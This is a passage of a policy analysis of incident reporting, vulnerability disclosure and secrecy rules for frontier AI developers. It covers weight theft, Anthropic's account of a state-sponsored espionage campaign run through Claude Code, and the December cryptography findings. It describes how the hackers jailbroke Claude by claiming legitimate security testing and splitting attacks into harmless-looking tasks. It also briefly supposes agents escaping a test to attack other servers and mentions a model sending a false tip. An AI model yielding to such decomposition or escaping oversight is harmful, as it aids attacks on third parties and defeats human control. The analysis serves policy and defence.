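The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered organisations to tell CISA about qualifying incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred, and about ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

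The law doesn't treat AI as a separate sector of critical infrastructure, but information technology is one. The 2024 proposal would have covered most IT companies above a small-business size limit and, under a separate test, companies that sell IT services to the federal government. A large AI developer would probably have met both criteria. Copying its model weights would probably have been a reportable incident, because the proposal included a "substantial loss of confidentiality" of a company's systems.

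The final rule may be narrower, as many commenters asked CISA to reduce its scope. In October, when the draft final rule was not public, the law firm Wiley listed the range of covered companies among the issues still worth lobbying about in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Others, including AI developers, can report voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect the information from disclosure. On 9 November, CISA introduced a more detailed form with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. A developer could use it to report the theft of its model weights.

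### Investors and essential services

A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2023 requires listed companies to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

More AI developers now have to follow this rule. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026).

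Anthropic would struggle to argue that the theft of its best model was immaterial, because its models make up most of the company's value. Google could more plausibly argue that the theft of one model was immaterial, because it earns most of its money from advertising, even though the danger to the public could be the same. The rule is meant to inform investors, and its disclosures are public, so the thief sees them at the same time as everyone else.

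NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires a first warning within 24 hours of discovery, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. It applies to listed types of organisation, which don't include AI developers but do include providers of cloud computing services, such as Google and Microsoft. A company that rents out access to a model over the internet might also qualify as a cloud provider, but it could dispute this.

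If NIS2 applies, the developer almost certainly has to report the theft. The detailed EU rules for cloud providers treat an incident as significant if it has led, or could lead, to the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. A developer's secret weights are a clear example, although the officials who wrote the rules were not thinking about AI in particular.

### Data-breach laws

Every US state requires companies to notify people when someone obtains certain personal information about them, such as a name together with a Social Security number. Since January 2026, California has given companies 30 days to do this. The intruders in the worked case took no customer records, so these laws don't apply.

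Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and researchers have extracted names, addresses and phone numbers from them. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Under EU data-protection law, the theft of such a model could therefore be a personal-data breach, which a company must normally report to a regulator within 72 hours. Officials could then learn about the theft, but the report would go to privacy specialists and would concern the exposure of personal data, which is the least dangerous part of the theft.

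### What developers have reported

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told employees and the board that April, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The New York Times revealed the intrusion about 15 months later, in July 2024.

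According to the newspaper, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government.

The first reason follows the logic of data-breach law, under which a theft matters if it affects customers. OpenAI was badly placed to judge the second. Intelligence agencies can compare an intrusion with others and may recognise who was behind it, but only if they know about it. A private hacker can also sell what they steal.

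OpenAI was much faster to disclose a less sensitive theft that affected customers. On 9 November 2025 its web analytics supplier, Mixpanel, learned that an attacker had exported data including the names and email addresses of OpenAI's business customers. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day. Two cases more than two years apart can't prove that the law caused the difference, and OpenAI had become a much larger company in between.

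In May 2022, a Google engineer began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. Google discovered this in December 2023 and went to the authorities, and FBI agents searched the engineer's home early the next month. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Even a 24-hour reporting deadline would have made little difference, because the uploads went unnoticed for about 19 months.

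### Why companies stay silent

A company that reports a theft admits that its security failed. Shareholders may sue, customers may leave, and investigators may want access to computers that engineers are trying to repair. If its logs are incomplete, the company also can't tell whether an intruder copied the weights or only looked at them, and lawyers will usually advise against reporting a theft that may not have happened.

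Developers have been much more forthcoming about mass querying. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of it in early 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Toner's testimony cites a letter that OpenAI sent to a congressional committee on competition with China. By April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had warned about the campaigns in a memo, and the three agencies issued their warning in September.

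The companies reported these distillation attacks voluntarily because they wanted the government to act against foreign competitors, and admitting that a competitor had queried their chatbots extensively was not very embarrassing. The government may not be able to do much about the attacks. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that its plan would frighten China's AI companies. But officials at least knew about the problem. Voluntary reporting works tolerably well when a company wants help, but much less well when it mainly wants to avoid blame.

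### A duty to report weight theft

State legislators have twice passed bills requiring developers to report stolen model weights even if no one was hurt. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, and the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 both covered the theft, accidental release and "escape" of model weights, as well as unauthorised access to them. Both required a report within 72 hours if the event showed an increased risk of severe harm.

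The simplest fix to SB 53 would be to delete the words that require death or injury. Cal OES could then receive the report in the worked case, and the law already allows it to pass incident reports to the federal government. Cal OES would need to pass them on quickly, because an emergency-management office can't trace a foreign hacking group.

Under a federal reporting duty, companies would report directly to agencies that can act on the information. CISA could create this duty without a new law if the final CIRCIA rule clearly covered frontier developers and listed theft of weights as a reportable incident. Because proof of copying may never be found, the deadline should start when the company reasonably believes that someone gained access, as it does under CIRCIA.

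Algorithmic secrets are harder to include in a reporting duty because engineers take some of them along when they change jobs. A duty limited to computer intrusions would avoid requiring a report for every resignation, and it would still have covered OpenAI's 2023 breach.

A company can report stolen weights only if it notices the theft. The EU Code helps by requiring companies to keep a secure register of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights, and to set up alerts for when someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device. The non-state attackers it describes are roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more and might never set off an alert.

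### Whether early notice helps attackers

Companies have a reasonable argument against reporting too soon. An intruder who learns that the company has noticed may destroy evidence, copy the remaining files faster or hide a second way in. Other attackers may try the same weakness before engineers can fix it. Once the theft is public, buyers will start looking for the stolen weights.

These are mostly arguments against telling the public. A confidential report to CISA or the FBI doesn't alert the intruder unless the government leaks it or the intruder has also broken into the government's systems. Hackers did break into some of CISA's systems in early 2024. The company can reduce the risk if its first report leaves out how its defences work and which weakness the intruder used, unless officials need to warn others about that weakness.

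The objection applies more strongly to the SEC rule because its disclosures are public. But the rule doesn't require technical details that would impede the company's response. The US attorney general can also delay disclosure, at first for up to 30 days, if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A company that wants this delay has to contact the government almost immediately, so the rule may give officials an early private warning even though it was written for investors.

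The company should give that warning by phone if the intruder is reading its internal messages, as the hacker at OpenAI was in 2023.

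## Sharing cyber threat intelligence and vulnerabilities found by AI

AI developers also learn about attacks on other people by watching hackers use their models. The models themselves can find flaws in software and cryptography that other organisations maintain. US law leaves developers largely free to decide whom to warn about these attacks and flaws.

### A spying campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It told the public on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

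Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The hackers told Claude that it was doing legitimate security tests and split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, though some of the login details Claude reported were invalid.

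Each victim could see only the intrusion into its own network, while Anthropic could see that the same people were behind all the intrusions. A developer in this position can give a government three kinds of information. Account details, such as payment records, help investigators trace the hackers. Indicators, such as the internet addresses the hackers used, let other organisations search their logs for the same intruders. Descriptions of the hackers' methods stay useful longer than indicators, because a hacker can change an address in minutes but takes longer to learn a new way of working.

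Security researchers criticised Anthropic's public report because it described the attack methods but included no indicators of compromise. Anthropic may have given indicators to the authorities, but other organisations could not use the report to check whether the same group had attacked them. Anthropic also had to correct the report, which at first greatly overstated the attack's speed. A government agency that receives such a report privately can question the figures before anyone relies on them.

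Anthropic voluntarily warned the victims and the authorities within days and the public after two months, which was a sensible order. SB 53, which took effect seven weeks after the public report, would probably not have required Anthropic to tell California, since nobody was hurt and there was no sign of losses near $1 billion.

### Channels for threat intelligence

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about cyber threats and vulnerabilities. Its checklist covers what happened, how the company noticed, which systems were involved and what indicators it found. The company marks who may receive the information, using a standard scale from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). CISA can then combine the report with others and warn likely targets. The playbook is mainly about attacks on AI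 systems, so it is not well suited to cases in which hackers use a working model to attack someone else.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks and power companies already have such centres, where members share warnings. An AI centre could connect developers with the hospitals and utilities that hackers attack using the developers' models. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members had signed their own agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. Governments are not parties to that agreement, so they learn what the companies tell each other only if a company passes it on.

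The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the main legal protection for sharing. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government despite other laws, and protects them from lawsuits if they follow its rules. It also exempts them from antitrust law when they share, and exempts what they send the government from public-records requests. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

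The Act's definitions were written for computer security. A hacker's internet address is clearly an indicator, but a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen probably isn't, because it does not threaten an information system. A developer that warns its rivals about such a prompt therefore can't count on the Act's protection.

The Act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025, while the espionage case was still secret, and revived it the day before Anthropic's public report. In early 2026 Congress extended it to 30 September 2026. Anything companies share after that date will be protected only if Congress renews the Act again, though anything they shared while it was in force stays protected. Because the Act keeps expiring, lawyers can't set up a routine for sharing under it, so some companies will share less even while it is in force.

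### How to disclose a flaw in someone else's software

Security researchers worked out a procedure for software flaws, called coordinated disclosure, long before AI models could find them:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and works out how serious it is.
2. The finder privately tells the maintainer, the company or volunteers responsible for the software. If many products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all their makers.
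3. The finder sets or negotiates a date for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, normally allows 90 days for a fix and then another 30 for users to install it.
4. The maintainer writes, tests and releases the fix.
5. The finder and the maintainer publish a description, with a catalogue number that lets users check whether they are exposed.

The deadline exists because some maintainers would otherwise do nothing. But the fix can reveal the flaw, since an attacker can compare the old code with the new, and AI makes that comparison faster. Users who are slow to update may therefore be in more danger after the fix is released than before.

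None of these steps requires a government, though an agency such as CISA can help by finding the right maintainer or warning operators of critical infrastructure. The maintainer is normally told first because only the maintainer can fix the software for everyone.

### More reports than repairs

In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck published a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models had found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The flaws marked as fixed were therefore about 4% of the total. This probably understates the repairs, since some maintainers may have fixed flaws without the ledger showing it, and others may have received their reports only recently.

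Even so, AI can find flaws faster than volunteers can fix them. Suppose a model finds 50 real flaws in a free software library in one day, and each takes four hours to reproduce, fix and test. A volunteer who can spare five hours a week will fix about 16 of them before a 90-day disclosure deadline. The finder must then publish the other 34 before they are fixed, or extend the deadline and leave users unaware of them.

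A developer can help by sending a tested fix with each report, and by reporting the most dangerous flaws first and spreading out the rest. This work is urgent because other people's models can find the same flaws. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

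In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered a new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury. The Treasury already oversees cybersecurity planning for the financial sector, though CISA has much more experience coordinating fixes for software flaws. A clearinghouse could identify when two developers report the same flaw, rank the reports and send them to whoever can fix the flaws. It would do little good if it only collected reports, because most maintainers already have more than they can handle. A central list of thousands of unfixed flaws would also attract hackers.

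The best measure of the clearinghouse's success would be how many flaws maintainers fix because of it. It had no visible part in the year's biggest vulnerability disclosure, the cryptography findings announced in December. The Treasury was not one of the three agencies that announced them, and the companies' statement did not mention the clearinghouse.

### Flaws in cryptography

Cryptography protects messages, payments and passwords by making some calculations easy for people who know a secret and very hard for everyone else. In elliptic-curve cryptography, which much of the internet uses, a computer starts with a public point P on a curve and a secret number k, and calculates a second public point:

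Q = kP

Calculating Q from k is quick, but on the common 256-bit curves, the best general method known before 2026 for finding k from Q took about 2^128 steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps per second would need around ten trillion years.

A mathematical weakness reduces the number of steps an attack takes. If a new method needed 2^100 steps, the same machine would take about 40,000 years, while 2^80 steps would take it two weeks. Cryptographers could call the curve "broken" in both cases, but only the second attack would let somebody read messages. An official who hears that a model has broken a code therefore has to ask how many steps the attack takes.

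Coordinated disclosure works badly for flaws in the mathematics of a cryptographic method, because no single maintainer can fix them. Every organisation that uses the method has to switch to another one, which takes years. The replacements are usually the "post-quantum" methods that NIST has standardised to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

A developer can safely publish this kind of discovery if nobody relies on the affected method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that affected no system in use: one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

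### Who learned about the December findings, and when

Later in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography that does protect the internet. They were testing unreleased models. The news spread in roughly this order:

1. The companies told the US government. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had done this "promptly", but they are not publishing exact dates. Anthropic had paused its cryptography research by October at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources. The agency therefore probably knew about some of the work roughly two months before the public did.
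2. The US government told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre through classified channels, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports.
3. Some technology companies received private briefings. The head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, wrote that "we were briefed on something", in a post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.
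4. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Eight technology companies backed the call to switch to post-quantum methods.
5. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had made the discoveries.

Nobody has published the dates of the British and company briefings, so either may have come first. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's incident rules clearly required a report at any stage, because a weakness that researchers find in a test has not yet harmed anyone.

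The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

### What the public could work out

The first public warnings were confusing. On 30 November, Anthropic had published separate research on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, and many people assumed that the NSA's warning two days later concerned that research. The NSA described a "significant threat" to sensitive information, while the joint NSA, CISA and White House statement found no "immediate and widespread threat". These statements can both be true, because an attack that only a rich government could afford would threaten military secrets long before bank accounts. Ollie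 Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, gave a similar explanation, telling reporters that exploiting the flaw would remain "the domain of national security".

NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published nothing about the matter until the evening of 3 December. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that NIST's short statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply that week while shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

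Secrecy about the algorithms did not last long either. The NSA had told operators which algorithms to remove, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from its list that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him the same about one of those curves. These are informed guesses, but a foreign intelligence agency can make them too. Officials can't tell defenders what to replace without giving attackers a good idea of where to look, so it is most important to protect the details of the attack methods.

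### The case for telling one government first

The companies needed to tell someone who could judge how serious the weaknesses were, and few organisations know more about codebreaking than the NSA. The NSA also defends the classified networks whose traffic a foreign state would most want to read. Both companies are American, and the Seoul commitments of 2024 specifically named a company's home government as a suitable recipient for sensitive information.

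This argument is stronger because the repair is slow. Britain wants to finish switching its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. If the companies had published a working method 90 days after finding it, as they might for an ordinary software flaw, attackers could have had more than three years to use it against organisations that followed the British timetable. With advance notice, the government could prepare guidance and recruit large companies to support it before attackers knew that such a method existed.

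On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

### The case against

The NSA is also a spy agency, so it can benefit from a weakness that everyone else needs to repair. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for spying, but Soghoian argues that the procedure favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. There is no public evidence that the NSA delayed a warning in order to exploit these weaknesses, but outsiders can't check because the companies and the government have withheld the dates.

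American officials would object if another country also insisted on hearing about flaws first. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to a ministry within 48 hours, and Western security experts fear that Chinese spies see the reports. That year an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free software library used worldwide, and told its maintainers. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for not telling it promptly. If every government insisted on hearing first, a flaw that affects everyone would give an advantage to whichever country's company found it.

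Weaknesses also stay secret for less time than they used to. Two companies found weaknesses within a few months of each other, though they have not said whether these were the same. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Spies can also record encrypted traffic now and read it once they have the means. Switching to better encryption later won't protect what they have already recorded, so each month without a public warning leaves more traffic exposed.

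The companies could avoid part of this harm without revealing how the attack works. A general warning to change methods, like the one on 2 December, gives defenders most of what they need. It could have come earlier and named the affected algorithms, since experts guessed them within days.

### From first notice to control

Reuters reports that the NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant finding in AI code-breaking and require security clearances for sensitive work. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be legally binding. Google and OpenAI have paused their cryptography research at the agency's request. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays the same Axios reporting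 and adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

This is close to the licensing that critics of reporting fear. Some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because researchers abroad would carry on, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

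The narrower justification for the pause is that, if a model can find new attacks faster than anyone can replace the affected systems, a short delay reduces the number of dangerous secrets that can leak. But a long delay leaves defenders relying on methods that no one on their side is testing. It also gives companies a reason to avoid looking for weaknesses, or to describe a finding as minor, if reporting it could stop their research.

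A fixed time limit would deal with much of this. The developer could tell the NSA, NIST and allied cyber agencies together, and they would all know from the start when the public would learn which methods to replace. Independent experts could check the findings in the meantime. Twenty-one cryptographers have formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise researchers on disclosing such advances, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026). The group has judged that Anthropic's published research of 30 November does not threaten cryptography in use. It could assess secret findings only if the companies and the government let its members see and then discuss them.

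## Secrecy, liability and who may see the reports

Governments keep most of what developers tell them out of public view. This protects trade secrets and makes developers more willing to be frank, but it also means the public can't see what officials do with the reports.

### After a report reaches Sacramento

According to Counsel Stack's copy of the code, SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from state agencies. As extra protection for the internal-use summaries, Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know the contents and guard the summaries against intruders.

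Cal OES and the state attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity. The permitted recipients do not include other developers, who may have the same fault in their own systems. The power to pass on reports also does not cover internal-use summaries, so if one described an alarming model that a developer was using in-house, the law would not expressly allow Cal OES to send the summary to CAISI, which has the staff to test the model.

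A report can lose some of its protection when one government body shares it with another. California's legislature has its own open-records law, and federal agencies answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A federal agency holding a California report would need grounds under federal law to withhold it, but it would usually have them because FOIA exempts confidential business information.

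Cal OES will find it hard to keep companies anonymous in the annual incident reports it must produce from 2027, because so few companies train frontier models. If the first report mentioned agents that escaped a test and attacked another company's servers, readers would think of OpenAI. Cal OES may therefore write very little, though outsiders would learn something new even from the number of incidents alone.

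### Confidentiality in Europe and New York

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that they obtain under the Act. Article 55 extends this protection to everything that developers of systemic-risk models submit. It is probably less complete than California's protection, because EU residents can request Commission documents under a 2001 regulation, and the Commission can't refuse on commercial grounds if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Someone requesting an incident report could at least argue that such an interest exists.

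Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements with it. British or American officials could learn this way about an incident that a developer reported only in the EU.

New York's reports will go to a department that has long held confidential files on banks and insurers. The state's freedom of information law lets any agency withhold trade secrets and information whose release would endanger computer systems, but the agency has to show that the exception applies to the particular record.

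### Why a frank report is risky to write

A useful report on the Hugging Face breach would explain that an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet activity in late May and that the leaders who handled the July crash did not learn what that activity meant. Another developer could use this to change how its own engineers raise alarms, but a plaintiff's lawyer would use it as evidence that the company had a warning about six weeks before the break-in. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

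California's public-records exemption only partly protects developers. It stops the public from getting a report from the state, but a plaintiff who sues the developer can still ask a court to order the company to hand over its own copy. The attorney general, who can seek penalties under SB 53, is also one of the officials who can pass incident reports on.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a developer's decision. Suppose an incident would cost the company $30 million in lawsuits if it became known, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it without a report.

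- If the developer stays silent, its expected cost is 20% of $31 million, including California's maximum fine of $1 million. That is $6.2 million.
- If it reports, and the report raises the chance of discovery to 50%, its expected cost is $15 million.
- If it reports, and the law keeps the report away from plaintiffs, the chance stays at 20% and the expected cost is $6 million.

Protecting the report makes honest reporting cost a company slightly less than staying silent. Without that protection, the fine for staying silent would have to exceed $45 million to have the same effect. Most companies would obey the law anyway, but these incentives affect how their lawyers interpret vague phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" and how much detail they leave in the report.

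### Safe harbours and what they give up

Legislators can protect developers that report in several ways, all of which cost somebody else something.

| Arrangement | What the developer gains | What others give up | In AI law now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The public and competitors can't easily get the report from the government | Outsiders can't check the developer or the officials | Yes, in California and the EU |
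| Legal privilege | It can refuse to hand over some of its lawyers' analysis | Courts and regulators may lose the best account of the cause | No special privilege for reports |
| Bar on use in court | Nobody can use the report as evidence against it | Victims must prove the same facts from other records | No |
| Reduced penalties | A smaller fine | Some deterrence | Only indirectly, in the EU |
| Immunity for prompt reports | No penalty for what it reports | The state can't punish carelessness that the developer admits in time | No |

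Companies already try to keep investigations privileged by having lawyers commission them, but this is unreliable. In 2020 a US court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a consultant's report on its data breach, although a law firm had overseen the work. Privilege also discourages companies from sharing documents with governments, because a company that does so voluntarily usually loses the privilege.

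Under CIRCIA, the cyber incident reporting law that Congress passed in 2022, courts can't admit a company's report as evidence, or any record the company made solely to prepare it. They can still admit server logs and ordinary emails. If CISA's final rule covers AI developers, a developer that reports stolen weights to CISA will have better legal protection than one that reports a deceptive model to Cal OES.

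The EU comes closest to offering reduced penalties. When the Commission fines the developer of a general-purpose model, it must take into account the developer's commitments under a code of practice. This rewards signing the code more than reporting an incident quickly. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing offers even less protection, because a court can draw its own conclusions from the facts in the report. In California, SB 53 excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. That helps a company whose first report turns out to be wrong, but not one whose report is accurate and embarrassing.

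Full immunity is easiest to defend for near misses. American aviation regulators waive penalties for pilots who promptly report many kinds of unintentional mistake, and an AI equivalent would have little downside when nobody has been hurt. When there is a victim, barring the use of the report in court seems better than full immunity, because the logs can still be used as evidence. That rule would need a separate duty to tell the victim, since people can't sue over an incident they don't know about. For example, the Philadelphia police could not have worked out from their own records that an AI model had sent the false murder tip.

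### The secret testing framework

The US government has also kept secret the rules under which developers give it their models. On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the voluntary framework required by Executive Order 14409 was complete, but the official would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold for covered models but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. The official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

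Some companies did see the White House framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that on 4 August officials went through the framework with a group of companies that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the discussions, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

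Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of government power, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the nonprofit's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without legislation or outside oversight.

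By 15 September the science office had released its first 132 pages of documents, but it had blacked out nearly everything in them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the process, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse.

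The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that on 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal.

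| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a statute that requires secrecy; privileged government deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 pages | Privileged government deliberations |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security; a statute that requires secrecy; confidential business information |

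In the index, the messages about trusted partners begin five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already clearing customers for early access while they were still writing the rules. The government identified only one record about its legal authority, a draft order from May.

### Whether the secrecy is justified

The government's main reason for secrecy is that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is most convincing for the names of the trusted partners. A hacker who knew which power companies had an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities would know where to steal access to it. The partner lists also come from the developers' confidential customer lists, which competitors would like to see.

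The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework is weaker. FOIA's national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and in August the White House official had seemed to treat the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may quote the classified threshold. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects threat information that companies share and does not obviously cover rules written by the government. The exemption for deliberations mainly protects advice that officials give one another before a decision, so it is harder to apply to a finished document that officials have discussed with companies.

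FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The office says there is no such part. But the executive order already publicly lists many of the subjects the framework must address, including cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk from insiders. A judge could settle the question by reading the seven pages in private, although American courts usually defer to the government on national security. No court had ruled on the refusal by early November.

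In a letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked for the framework's standards, requirements and structure, but accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs the framework because it is writing its own AI rules. The signatories included the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as the consumer group Public Citizen.

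The government's actions in June strengthen the critics' case. According to Forlini, it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market with export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. Another developer would want to know what standard those models had failed to meet. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That claim is hard to assess without the framework's text, which is a good reason to publish the rules and keep only the benchmark, the threshold and the partners' names secret.

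Protect Democracy received its refusal 84 days after its request, and in that time a developer can release a new model and have another in testing. The refusal was quick by current standards, and the group had lawyers and a court case to help. Federal agencies' backlog of FOIA requests reached a record high in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer even simple requests.

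### Limits on CAISI's publications

The public has also lost most of its access to the test results. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats the report and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The officials were reportedly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed a web page about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

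Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June. Budd (2026) agreed that the NSA should help secure critical infrastructure, but asked both men to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's models had warned American businesses about the models' security flaws. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify blocking the reports.

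The pause was not complete. In July, CAISI and UK AISI released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights (cited in Khanna, 2026). They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had instructed it in the AI Action Plan to evaluate them for both.

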